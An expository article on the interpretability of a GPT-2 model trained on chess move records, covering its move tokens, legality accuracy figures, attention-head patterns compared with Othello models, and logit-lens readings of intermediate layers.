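# What the Attention Heads and Layers of a Chess-Trained GPT-2 Contribute to Choosing Moves

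## How a GPT-2 learns chess from written moves

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its design isn't specific to English, so the same network can learn from written records of chess games. In *Learning Chess Blindfolded*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 this way, giving it the moves but never the board.

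The network, called the LCB model after the paper's title, has since become useful for interpretability research, the study of what a trained network computes internally. It is small enough to inspect piece by piece, and most questions about a position have exact answers under the rules of chess. In 2024, Davis and Sukthankar's *Decoding Chess Mastery* examined how the model's internal parts contribute to the choice of a move.

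### Moves as tokens

A token, the unit that a language model reads and writes, is nearly always the name of a square in the LCB model. Toshniwal and colleagues wrote their games in UCI (Universal Chess Interface) notation, a format that chess programs use, which records the square a piece leaves followed by the square it lands on. The opening "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3" contains three moves, counting each player's turn as one move, and becomes six tokens: e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3.

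The notation does not name the moving piece or mark captures or checks. Castling is written like any other king move. Only a pawn promotion adds a third token, for the new piece. Chess books would write the third move above as Nf3, with N for knight, but Toshniwal and colleagues preferred UCI because the source square identifies the piece unambiguously, which they later use in their tests.

Each move is written as two tokens, so the model needs two predictions to make a move. It first processes the game so far and assigns a probability to each possible source square. A program picks one, appends it to the record and runs the model again to get the destination square. The two predictions are different problems, since the first determines which piece to move and the second determines where it should go.

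Splitting a move across tokens is a design choice. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026), a benchmark for tracking positions, gives every combination of source, destination and promotion its own token, 20,480 in all, so one token holds a whole move. In the LCB model, the two jobs alternate along the sequence, and a component that matters for one may do little for the other.

The LCB model has no filter to stop it from naming an empty square, so any ability to play legal moves comes from its training. A newer chess transformer, *CHSM8* (2026), scores only the moves that a rules program lists as legal, so it cannot play an illegal one.

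### Rebuilding the position from the history

An example from Toshniwal and colleagues shows how much the tokens leave out. After the game "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6" and the source square f1, the legal destinations are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. But f1 has not appeared earlier in the game. A white bishop stands there because it started there and no move has touched the square since, and the network has to learn that starting position during training. The bishop can leave only because the first move took a pawn off e2. If the model predicted g1, it would be treating the piece as something other than a bishop, and if it predicted g2, it would be ignoring the white pawn there.

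For Walker and Lyons, a position includes the piece locations, whose turn it is, which castling rights remain, and whether an en passant capture (a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after an enemy pawn's two-square advance) is available. A king that has returned to its original square can't castle, even if it first moved thirty moves earlier. Different move sequences can also lead to the same arrangement of pieces, as "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6" and "g1f3 b8c6 e2e4 e7e5" do.

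Other chess transformers do not have to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. *Chessformer* (2026) takes the 64 squares of the current board as its tokens, so the location of every piece is available before the first layer. Some of the LCB model's layers must work out these locations, so a finding about "early layers" in one kind of network may not apply to the other.

### The network and its training

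The LCB model has GPT-2 small's architecture, with 12 layers, 12 attention heads in each layer, and vectors of 768 numbers. It has about 85 million parameters. Toshniwal and colleagues trained it from random parameters, so it started with none of the language that OpenAI's model had learned. The vocabulary has 77 tokens: the 64 squares, four promotion symbols, six piece letters used in variants of the experiment, and three special markers, such as one for the start of a game.

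The games came from Millionbase, a free collection of about 2.9 million games. After removing duplicates and very short or very long games, the researchers drew 200,000 at random for the largest training set. These averaged about 75 moves each. The researchers too must be counting each player's action as a move, because they kept games of up to 150 moves so that each would fit in the model's 512-token window, and 150 moves by each player would take 600 tokens. Training took less than a day on a single graphics card.

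The training objective is the usual one for language models. For a game with tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n$, training adjusts the parameters to reduce

$$L = -\sum_{i} \log p(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i),$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. Winning does not enter the formula. If a player left a queen to be captured, the model scores better for having expected the blunder than for having preferred a sound move. As Davis and Sukthankar put it, the model "does not play to win". It estimates what the players in such a game would do next, so any strength in its moves comes by way of the strength of the players it imitates.

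### One token's path through a layer

For each token, the network keeps a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. It begins as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token (say, f1) and one for its place in the sequence (say, thirteenth). Each layer then adds to it twice, once through attention and once through a feed-forward network. Each addition remains in the vector unless a later one cancels it.

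Attention moves information between tokens. In each head, three learned matrices turn the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each 64 numbers long. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the results into weights that sum to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{64})} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \qquad a_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{for } j > i.$$

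The second condition keeps the future hidden: without it, the model could copy the next token during training instead of predicting it. The head then mixes the values according to the weights, and a fourth matrix $W_O$ converts the mixture back to 768 numbers:

$$\text{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j.$$

The attention weights $a_{ij}$ determine where the head draws information from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it carries over. A table of the weights therefore shows only part of what a head does.

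Next comes the feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. It expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result to 768 again. With $x$ for the vector on entering a layer (and leaving out a rescaling step that GPT-2 applies before each part), the whole layer is

$$x' = x + \sum_{h=1}^{12} \text{head}_h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{FF}(x').$$

In the bishop example, the first-layer vector for the token f1 contains little beyond the token's identity and its position, 13. A head could attend to the token e2 at position 1 and add information that the pawn has left that square. The feed-forward layer could then combine this with the fact that a bishop starts on f1, and raise the scores of the squares along the open diagonal. This example illustrates what the parts can do and is not a finding about the LCB model.

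The token e2 has only a start marker before it, so its vector holds little information no matter how many layers it passes through. The token h6, at position 12, can draw on the whole game so far, and after several layers its vector may hold a summary of the position. The model could then use that summary at f1 instead of going back over the moves one at a time.

After the twelfth layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into 77 scores, or logits, one per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Since every layer only adds to the same vector, a researcher can apply the final matrix and softmax after any layer to get a provisional prediction.

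### What the 97.7% figure measures

Toshniwal and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 prompts from games they had set aside. Each prompt consisted of the first 51 to 100 moves of a game, followed by the source square of the next move in that game. They left out pawn moves because pawns have few options. The model's most probable next token was a legal destination for 97.7% of the prompts.

The test behind the 97.7% figure gives the model half of each move, so it doesn't measure the share of the model's whole moves that are legal, though people often quote it that way. Davis and Sukthankar do, and Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, list it as a "legal rate" beside the 99.9% of their own network, a 12-layer GPT-2 trained on 94 million games. A whole-move rate would also count errors where the model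 picks an empty square or a piece that cannot move. It would include pawn moves and openings too, which are probably easier, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 97.7%.

Davis and Sukthankar also report that, in actual play, the model can regularly make thirty complete moves before it suggests an illegal one. If each choice had a 97.7% chance of being legal, thirty in a row would be legal about half the time. The two figures are therefore compatible, but neither gives the rate at which complete moves are legal.

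On the same prompts, the model predicted the player's exact destination 52.0% of the time, compared with 19.6% for a random choice among the legal destinations. So the model has learned a good deal about which legal moves people prefer, as well as which moves are legal. This score doesn't show how it arrives at those preferences.

Of 1,000 predictions by the network trained on 200,000 games, one gave a piece a kind of move it can never make, ten ran through another piece or landed on one of the player's own, and twelve left the player's own king in check. With 15,000 training games, the counts were 168, 48 and 40. With more data, the network identifies the piece on the source square almost perfectly, but errors that depend on several pieces at once fall more slowly.

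Toshniwal and colleagues also prompted the model with a different piece, chosen at random from those that could legally move, and legal accuracy fell to 91.9%. They suggest that the network may partly imitate familiar moves instead of applying a general rule about blocked paths and checks. Their other explanations are that the random pieces sometimes had no sensible move, and that kings, which are easy to move into danger, made up about a third of these prompts, compared with 13% of the original ones.

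The extra kings cannot fully explain the higher error rate, because it also rose for rooks alone. The model sent the rook along a blocked path in 3 of 355 cases when the player had really moved a rook, and in 17 of 267 cases when the rook was chosen at random. The rules for rooks are the same in both tests, so the model seems to produce legal moves partly by relying on which moves people tend to play.

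Walker and Lyons designed their benchmark around the worry that success on human games may reflect memorised openings and common arrangements of pieces. Alongside human games, it includes games in which both sides choose uniformly at random among their legal moves. They trained networks directly to report the position. Accuracy on human games largely levelled off at around 18 million parameters, but on random games of the same length, the architectures still differed in accuracy at about 40 million. Toshniwal and colleagues took all their prompts from human games.

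The piece letters in the vocabulary allowed a more direct test of piece tracking. Toshniwal and colleagues trained another version of the model with the letter of the moving piece inserted before 15% of the moves. They could then end a prompt with a letter such as N, for knight, and check whether the model named the square of a knight that could move. The model named the square of a movable piece of the right kind in 100.0% of cases when the letter matched the player's actual move, and in 99.6% when it matched some other movable piece. This is strong evidence that a network of this size can track where pieces are from the moves alone, at least in human games.

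Davis and colleagues report the LCB model's accuracy over every token instead of selected prompts. The model's top choice was the actual next token 60.4% of the time, and the actual token was among its top five choices 93.9% of the time. Its perplexity was 3.486, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among three and a half equally likely tokens.

Toshniwal and colleagues had reported a perplexity of 7.7 per move on their own test games, or roughly 2.8 per token. The gap is probably due to the choice of games. Davis and colleagues evaluated on fast games from the website Lichess, by players of widely varying strength, while Millionbase is a collection of higher-quality games. Davis and Sukthankar also used Lichess games to study the model's internals, so they examined the network on games somewhat different from those it was trained on.

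### Limiting attention to 50 tokens

A player who can see the board hardly needs the game's history. To test how much the LCB model depends on that history, Toshniwal and colleagues trained versions that could attend to only the previous 50 tokens, about 25 moves, and gave them the same destination test. The table shows the percentage of answers that were legal and the percentage that were exact.

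| Training games | Legal, full attention | Legal, 50 tokens | Exact, full attention | Exact, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0 | 69.5 | 26.7 | 23.1 |
| 50,000 | 92.9 | 86.0 | 42.2 | 35.8 |
| 200,000 | 97.7 | 95.8 (doubtful) | 52.0 | 51.6 (doubtful) |

The restriction lowered legal accuracy by 4.5 points with the smallest training set and 6.9 with the middle one. With 200,000 games the loss appears to shrink to 1.9 points, but that row is suspect because all five of its published figures are identical to those for the Performer, a transformer that approximates attention to save computation. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2022), the conference version, contains the same two identical rows.

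The error counts suggest that the repeated figures belong to the Performer and were copied into the 50-token model's row. The Performer made 42 errors of the main kinds in 1,000 predictions and 95 errors on the randomly chosen pieces, which match the reported 95.8% and 90.5%. The 50-token model's real result at this size is probably missing, so the claim that a longer view of the game helps rests on the two smaller training sets.

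The experiment gives only limited evidence about memory, because the restricted models lost direct access to the opening but not necessarily all access. If the attention limit applies within each layer, as it normally does in models of this kind, one token can take in information from 49 places back, and a later token can take it from there in the next layer. Twelve layers could relay information across almost 600 places this way, and the test prompts were at most about 200 tokens long. The result is consistent with a network that benefits from attending directly to old moves, but it doesn't show how much of the position the network carries forward in summary form.

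### Pattern recognition, look-ahead and search

These accuracy figures don't show how the model chooses among legal moves. It could use pattern recognition, look-ahead or search. Pattern recognition means choosing a move because it tended to come next in similar games, without representing anything that would come after it. Look-ahead means using an internal representation of a future move to choose the present one. Search means comparing several lines of future play before choosing.

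Chess programs traditionally use an explicit search procedure that tries out moves and evaluates the resulting positions. The LCB model has no such procedure around it, but the network could still do something similar internally. Strong play alone would not show that it does. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a network from the Leela Chess Zero project that takes the board position as direct input and plays at grandmaster level from one pass, with no outside search. Its strength could come from a very large stock of patterns, from calculation inside the layers, or from both.

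Comparing the layers might help show whether the model recognises familiar situations or looks ahead. Davis and Sukthankar found that the LCB model's early layers already favour moves that the last layer ranks highly. They could not establish what the final five layers do, though they suspected long-term strategy. The early layers may recognise a familiar situation while the later ones check a few candidate moves against what would follow. But the later layers could equally be removing illegal squares, adjusting to the strength of the players, or sharpening the probabilities of moves already in the lead. All of these would change the ranking late in the computation, so a late change is not by itself evidence of look-ahead. To demonstrate look-ahead, a researcher would have to find a future move represented inside the network and show that the present choice depends on it.

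## What the attention heads attend to in each layer

The LCB model has 144 attention heads, and any information about earlier moves that it uses to choose the next one comes through them. Davis and Sukthankar examined which earlier tokens each head draws on and found that dozens of heads follow the regular order of the written record, in which source and destination squares alternate and the players take turns.

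### One averaged table per head

Davis and Sukthankar took 1,000 games from Lichess's open database, removed duplicates and kept the first 20 tokens of each game, which cover five moves by each side. Equal lengths make the games easy to compare, but limit the data to openings. Truncating the games also excludes pawn promotions, whose extra token would break the alternation between source and destination squares.

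With $a^{(g)}_{ij}$ as a head's attention weight in game $g$, Davis and Sukthankar computed the average over the games:

$$\bar a_{ij} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{g=1}^{1000} a^{(g)}_{ij}.$$

Each head thus gets one 20-by-20 table. Each row stands for the latest token the model has received, and the columns stand for the tokens the head can attend to.

Davis and Sukthankar describe their patterns by what the model is choosing next, so "when selecting a destination" refers to the row for a source square.

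The tables list token positions in the game record, not squares or pieces. In games without promotions, a token's position determines its role. Starting at token 1, the roles repeat every four tokens: White's source square, White's destination, Black's source square, Black's destination. A head could therefore pick out all of White's destinations (tokens 2, 6, 10 and so on) by token position alone.

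### Eight patterns in one short game

The opening "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5" has ten tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | e2 | e4 | e7 | e5 | g1 | f3 | b8 | c6 | f1 | b5 |

After c6, the model has to choose White's next source square, and after f1, the bishop's destination. The next table applies Davis and Sukthankar's descriptions to these two choices.

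| Pattern | Tokens attended to when choosing the source (after c6) | Tokens attended to when choosing the destination (after f1) |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | e2, e7, g1, b8 | e4, e5, f3, c6 |
| Big checkers, own moves | e2, e4, g1, f3 | e2, e4, g1, f3 |
| Big checkers, opponent's moves | e7, e5, b8, c6 | e7, e5, b8, c6 |
| Window pane | all, about equally | e4, f3 |
| Columns, source version | e2, e7, g1, b8 | e2, e7, g1, b8, f1 |
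| Columns, destination version | e4, e5, f3, c6 | e4, e5, f3, c6 |
| Waffle | e4, e5, f3, c6 | f1 |
| Backslash | g1 | f3 |
| Amorphous | all, diffusely | all, diffusely |
| Polysemantic (L4H12) | whole moves, with extra weight on g1 | whole moves, with extra weight on f3 |

A checkers head attends to earlier squares of the same kind, source or destination, as the one the model is choosing. For example, the squares two, four, six and eight tokens before the source square f1 are also sources, while those at the same distances before the destination b5 are destinations. The dark cells shift by one column from each row to the next, which makes the table look like a chessboard.

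Big checkers heads attend to whole moves. The model chooses f1 and b5 in two successive steps. The head attends to the same pairs of tokens at both steps, so the dark cells form two-by-two blocks. One version of the pattern covers the moves of the player whose turn it is, and the other covers the opponent's. The blocks change places when the turn passes to Black.

These rules are simple enough to write as arithmetic. If $t$ is the position of the token that the model is choosing, a checkers head attends to earlier positions $j$ where $t - j$ is even. A backslash head attends to $j = t - 4$ alone. Since $\lceil t/2 \rceil$ is the number of the move that token $t$ belongs to, an own-move big checkers head attends to earlier moves for which

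$$\lceil t/2 \rceil - \lceil j/2 \rceil$$

is even, and an opponent-move head to those for which it is odd.

Four tokens make up one move by each player, so looking back four tokens from f1 leads to g1, White's previous source square, and looking back four from b5 leads to f3, White's previous destination. Each row of the table has one dark cell, always the same distance back, so the dark cells form a single sloping line, hence the name "backslash". Davis and Sukthankar found two such heads, L1H5 and L1H12. Their wording could also mean four tokens before the latest token. In that case, the line would move by one cell, and the head would attend to a destination when the model is choosing a source, and vice versa.

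A columns head attends either to all earlier source squares or to all earlier destinations in every row, regardless of what the model is choosing, which produces vertical stripes. A window pane head has a different pattern in one of every four rows. In Davis and Sukthankar's example, the head attends only to White's earlier destinations when the model is choosing a destination for White, and about equally to everything at the other three steps.

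The waffle pattern occurs in one head, L3H5. When the model is choosing a source square, this head attends equally to both players' earlier destination squares. When the model is choosing a destination, the head attends only to the source square just named. Because that square is the latest token, the head can then only transform information already in that token's vector.

The last two labels, amorphous and polysemantic, describe heads with less regular attention tables. An amorphous head's average attention has no clear structure, and Davis and Sukthankar found such heads only in layer 12 (heads 1 to 3). Polysemantic heads combine several patterns. For example, L4H12 combines big checkers with a backslash.

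The model could use these patterns to work out which squares are occupied. White's earlier destinations, e4 and f3, now hold White's pieces, so the bishop cannot land there. Pieces have left the earlier source squares, such as e2. But if the knight later moves from f3 to g5, f3 will still be among White's past destinations even though it is empty. The model has to tell current destinations from outdated ones somehow, and the averaged tables do not show how.

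### Where the patterns occur

The four common patterns account for 37 of the 144 heads: 20 big checkers, 7 columns, 7 window pane and 3 checkers. By layer, the counts are:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads with a common pattern | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Layers 1 to 7 contain 32 of the 37 big checkers heads, which make up 38% of the heads in those layers. In layers 8 to 12, the share is 8%. Layers 5 and 6 have the most, with half of the total between them.

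The number of common patterns does not drop sharply after layer 7, where Davis and Sukthankar divide the layers. Layer 9 has as many as layer 3. The counts also understate how regular layer 1 is, because two of its heads show a backslash pattern, which is not one of the four common patterns.

About three quarters of the heads (107) fall outside the common patterns. Davis and Sukthankar say that many heads mix several patterns but don't say how many. They sorted the tables by inspection, so another researcher might sort them differently. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more systematic method, in which a type of network designed for images learns to reconstruct attention patterns and researchers then use it to search for recurring ones. This would help classify the remaining heads more consistently, but the labels would still describe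 only the shape of each head's attention.

### Similar heads in Othello models

Researchers have found some of the same regularities in models of Othello, a game in which players take turns placing discs and turn over the opponent's discs caught between their own. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained a version of Othello-GPT with eight layers and eight heads per layer on random legal games. Like the LCB model, this network receives only the moves.

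The attention heads in the chess-trained GPT-2 can be sorted into four main types. Own-move heads attend to earlier moves by the player whose turn it is, and opponent-move heads attend to earlier moves by the other player. Last-token heads attend to one of the two most recent moves, and first-token heads attend to the first move of the game.

The own-move and opponent-move heads in Othello are the counterparts of the big checkers heads, which attend to every second move when moves take two tokens. An Othello move needs only one token, the square where the disc goes, so the Othello heads attend to every second token and look like the LCB model's checkers heads. But the checkers heads separate source squares from destinations, so they have no equivalent in Othello.

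The pattern across layers is similar too. Own-move and opponent-move heads make up 62.5% of the Othello network's first layer, 75% of the second and almost all of the third and fourth. They make up about 87% of layers 5 and 6, but only 22% of layer 7 and 27% of layer 8. (According to the paper's text, layers 1 to 4 contain only these two types, which conflicts with its table for layers 1 and 2.) First-token heads appear mainly in the last two layers. In later layers, own-move and opponent-move heads tend to attend only to the most recent moves.

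Two separately trained networks, one for chess and one for Othello, thus both have many heads that separate the players' moves, mostly before the final layers. This makes the LCB pattern less likely to be an accident of one training run. But the evidence for the Othello layers is limited, because Hazineh and colleagues classified the heads from a single sample game. Davis and Sukthankar averaged over a thousand games, which gives a better idea of what is typical, but averaging also has a drawback.

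### What the average leaves out

Averaging a head's attention over many games preserves patterns that depend on a token's place in the record but blurs those that depend on the chess position. Suppose a head always attends to the most recent capture. The capture comes at token 6 in one game and token 14 in another, and some games have none in the first ten moves. Averaged over a thousand games, the head's attention would look faint and spread out, even though it follows an exact rule in every game. A head that always attends to the token four places back would still show a sharp line.

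*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* describes this division for the first layer of the original, English-language GPT-2 small. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates each attention weight as the product of a positional part $p_{ij}$ and a content part $c_{ij}$, rescaled so that each row sums to 1:

$$a_{ij} \approx \frac{p_{ij}\,c_{ij}}{\sum_{m \le i} p_{im}\,c_{im}}.$$

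Each head's positional part either favours nearby tokens, fades slowly with distance, or is uniform. None alternates from token to token as the chess patterns do, presumably because English has no fixed structure that repeats every two tokens.

The backslash heads of the LCB model almost certainly rely on position. They are in the first layer, where a token's vector contains only its identity and its place, and a head cannot tell from a square's name that it came four tokens ago. The later heads are less clear, because by then the vectors could also record whether a token is a source or a destination. Games with promotions could show which information these heads use. A promotion adds a token that shifts everything after it by one place, so a head that relied on position would start to confuse sources with destinations.

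Openings make it harder to tell whether a head attends to a token because of its place in the sequence or because of its content. Many games begin with e2e4, so a head that seems to attend to the first two tokens might be attending to the king's pawn. The excerpts are also too short to show how far back a head can attend. Davis and Sukthankar write that checkers heads usually attend to the full history, but the history here is at most 20 tokens, and even the restricted models could attend to 50.

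An average can still help describe what a head typically does. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, averaged attention by pairs of tokens (words or word pieces) instead of by positions. They used these averages and the network's weights to predict the average vector of each common token at every layer of GPT-2 small. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity between the predicted and actual vectors was above 0.9 through the middle layers and above 0.75 at the end.

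Adler and colleagues also replaced the attention of Pythia models with its average at different stages of training. Early in training, the replacement did not worsen the models' predictions. It began to worsen them around the time the models learned to continue a sequence by copying what had followed it earlier in the text. Some of the important computation in a mature model therefore depends on how attention departs from its average. Adler and colleagues measured these departures for each head, and the heads with the largest departures included many that earlier research had linked to using the context.

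The same approach would suit the LCB model. A researcher could subtract the averaged table from a head's attention in each game and see how much remains. Some big checkers heads might use position to find White's moves and then use the state of the board to select among them. The averaged table would look much the same whether or not a head also used the state of the board.

### Are the diffuse heads in the last layer state-dependent?

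Davis and Sukthankar suggest that the amorphous heads in layer 12 are "likely highly state-dependent", meaning what they attend to varies with the position on the board. That would fit with early layers gathering the moves and the last layer responding to the particular position, but a diffuse average attention pattern doesn't establish this.

In the row for the eighth token, one head might give each of the eight tokens a weight of 1/8 in every game, while another might put all its weight on a single token that changes from game to game. Both would average 1/8 for every token, but the standard deviation of each weight between games would be 0 for the first head and about 0.33 for the second. The paper gives an overall standard deviation of 0.133 for its pictured values, but this appears to measure variation between cells rather than between games.

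Heads that really do attend evenly exist in other models. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), a network receives the steps of a walk on a grid, and a first-layer head gives nearly equal weight to all of them. The walker's location $x_t$ is the sum of its steps $s_i$, so averaging the steps gives

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} s_i = \frac{x_t}{t}.$$

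This head's attention is the same whatever path the walker takes, but its output depends on where the walker is. A head in the LCB model that spreads its attention evenly could likewise carry information about the game without focusing on any particular move. That information would be less complete than in the walk, because the order of chess moves often determines which piece stands on a square, but a rough summary could still help.

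The start marker could be another explanation. A table with 20 rows for 20 square tokens has no row for it. If the model received the marker and Davis and Sukthankar left out its column, a head that put most of its weight on the marker would show only the small remaining weight, spread over the other tokens. In language models, heads with little to contribute often put a lot of attention on the first token, because their weights have to sum to 1. The first-token heads in the last layers of the Othello network might be an example. Measuring how attention varies between games, with the marker included, would help considerably in settling the question.

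### Large weights with small effects

Even a perfectly regular pattern shows only where a head draws information from. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) explains that a large weight on a very small vector adds little to the output. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 gives a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 gives one of length 0.4. In an attention table, the first token would look four times as important as the second, although it contributes a fifth as much.

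Direction matters as well, because contributions can cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how much a token contributes to an attention output $o_i$ by

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\|u_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i, u_j),$$

where $u_j = W_O v_j$ is the vector that the head would add if it attended only to token $j$. The contribution is negative if that vector points against the total output.

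In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variation in this measure for tokens after the first, and weights and direction together explained 83%. For the first token, attention weights explained only 8%. Cunningham and Cirone also removed tokens that various measures ranked as important or unimportant, and checked how much the predictions of four language models changed. Raw attention was the least reliable of these measures. A chess model might behave differently, but its attention tables would not show whether it does.

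Davis and Sukthankar did not remove any heads, so they do not know which of the 144 heads the model needs. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the debate over using attention maps as evidence in language models. Researchers have found that very different attention patterns can lead to the same prediction, and that removing heavily attended words can have little effect. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, but that testing them requires interventions such as ablation.

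Ablation can be hard to interpret when several heads do the same thing. Removing one of the 20 big checkers heads might have no effect because the other 19 compensate, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the pattern is useless. It would be better to remove all the own-move heads together, then all the opponent-move heads, and compare each result with the effect of removing the same number of unclassified heads from the same layers. Toshniwal and colleagues already sort illegal destinations by type. If own-move heads help the model track its own pieces, removing them should produce more moves that land on those pieces.

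A milder intervention would replace a head's attention in every game with its averaged table. If the model still predicted equally well, the average would sufficiently describe that head's attention. Interventions also need care. Litman, studying a chess transformer that imitates human play, found that earlier causal evidence had given a "spurious picture" of one head.

### From a pattern to a function

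Researchers have gone further with Othello, tracing what information some heads carry. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) split the output of each layer of a six-layer Othello model into features. A feature is a direction in the model's vectors that often has a readable meaning, such as "this square holds an opponent's disc".

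One head attends to the opponent's moves, so its attention follows an alternating pattern. The largest contributions to this attention came from the position vectors and from features for the colour of the player who made each move. The pattern therefore depends partly on position in the sequence and partly on information that earlier layers had computed.

He and colleagues then traced a feature that describes several squares after the eighth move of a game. One head brought information from move 6, made by the same player, and another from move 7, made by the opponent. At move 7, the model represented some black discs as belonging to the player who had just moved, and at move 8 it represented them as the opponent's. Separate heads for the two players make sense here because the model can use information from a player's own moves unchanged, but has to reverse which player owns each disc when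 the information comes from the opponent's moves.

In each case, a single head supplied nearly all of the contribution that He and colleagues traced. But those contributions accounted for only a small part of the feature's strength. The researchers selected a few clear examples and did not claim to explain the whole model.

The big checkers heads in the LCB model also come in an own-move and an opponent-move version, so they may do something similar. Unlike Othello discs, chess pieces leave their squares, so the model would have to combine this information with a record of departures. In 2025, Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* described how chess models do this as unknown and proposed an algorithm for a GPT-2-style network.

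Attention is easier to compare with the board when the model receives the position itself. In the blog post *Training GPT-2 on Stockfish Games* (2024), Poupart further trained the English-trained GPT-2 on games that the chess program Stockfish had played against itself. The input was the current position in FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation), which lists the pieces in a line of text. Poupart then projected the attention onto the pieces on the board.

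In the first layer, head L1H7 seemed to focus on knights, but only when the tokenizer had merged the knight's letter with a neighbouring piece's into one token. The apparent chess concept may therefore have been an artifact of tokenization. In the last layer, L12H2 seemed to focus on the "player to move best-placed pawn". These results come from inspecting individual positions, without averaging or ablation, and Poupart calls them rough and preliminary.

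One of those positions shows how hard it is to infer a move from an attention map. After the moves e2e3, e7e5 and d1f3, most heads in the last layer attended strongly to Black's pawn on e5, but the model moved the pawn on c7. The map would look the same whether the attention to e5 had little effect or the e5 pawn was part of the reason for moving the c7 pawn.

The LCB model's tables correspond even less directly to the board, since their columns stand for squares named in past moves. If the model represents a predicted future move, that representation must be inside the vectors, without a column of its own. The Leela Chess Zero network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) has a token for every square, including empty ones, so its piece-movement heads can link a piece to squares it has not yet reached.

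## Reading a provisional move from each layer

An attention table shows where a head gets its information, but not how that information affects the network's choice of move. Davis and Sukthankar therefore also converted the residual stream after each of the LCB model's 12 layers into scores for the 77 tokens, as if the network ended there, and compared those scores with the real output.

### The logit lens

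The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*, and named it the logit lens. To apply it to the LCB model, a researcher runs the model on a game and saves the residual stream at the latest token after every layer. Each saved vector then goes through the two operations that normally follow layer 12: a final normalisation (LN), and multiplication by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which produces one score per token in the vocabulary. With $h^{(\ell)}$ for the 768 numbers after layer $\ell$,

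$$\text{LogitLens}(h^{(\ell)}) = \text{LN}(h^{(\ell)})\,W_U.$$

At layer 12 the result, after softmax, is simply the model's prediction.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the lens as setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. If $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to the stream, the real output is

$$\text{LN}\Big(h^{(\ell)} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{12} F_k\Big)\,W_U,$$

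and the lens leaves out the sum.

The final normalisation affects the reading more than its name suggests. In GPT-2 it is

$$\text{LN}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 768 numbers, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are vectors that the model learns in training. Dividing by $\sigma$ mainly changes how confident a reading looks. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the first option a probability of 67%, and scores of 6, 3 and 0 give it 95%, with the order unchanged. But $\gamma$ strengthens some of the 768 entries and weakens others, and $\beta$ adds a fixed amount to each, so both can change which square comes first.

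Davis and Sukthankar write that they applied the unembedding matrix directly to the saved vectors, and they do not mention the normalisation. If they left it out, they compared unnormalised readings from intermediate layers with a normalised output, which could explain some of the disagreement in early layers.

As nostalgebraist points out, a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same output, which would make the lens's intermediate readings meaningless. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 mostly doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep information in the same format. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Even so, nostalgebraist warns that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

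### The bishop on c1

Davis and Sukthankar illustrate the method with a game in which White has just named c1, where a bishop stands, as the source square. For each layer, they colour the squares of a chessboard by probability. The model's final choice is e3, and its preference for e3 is visible from layer 2.

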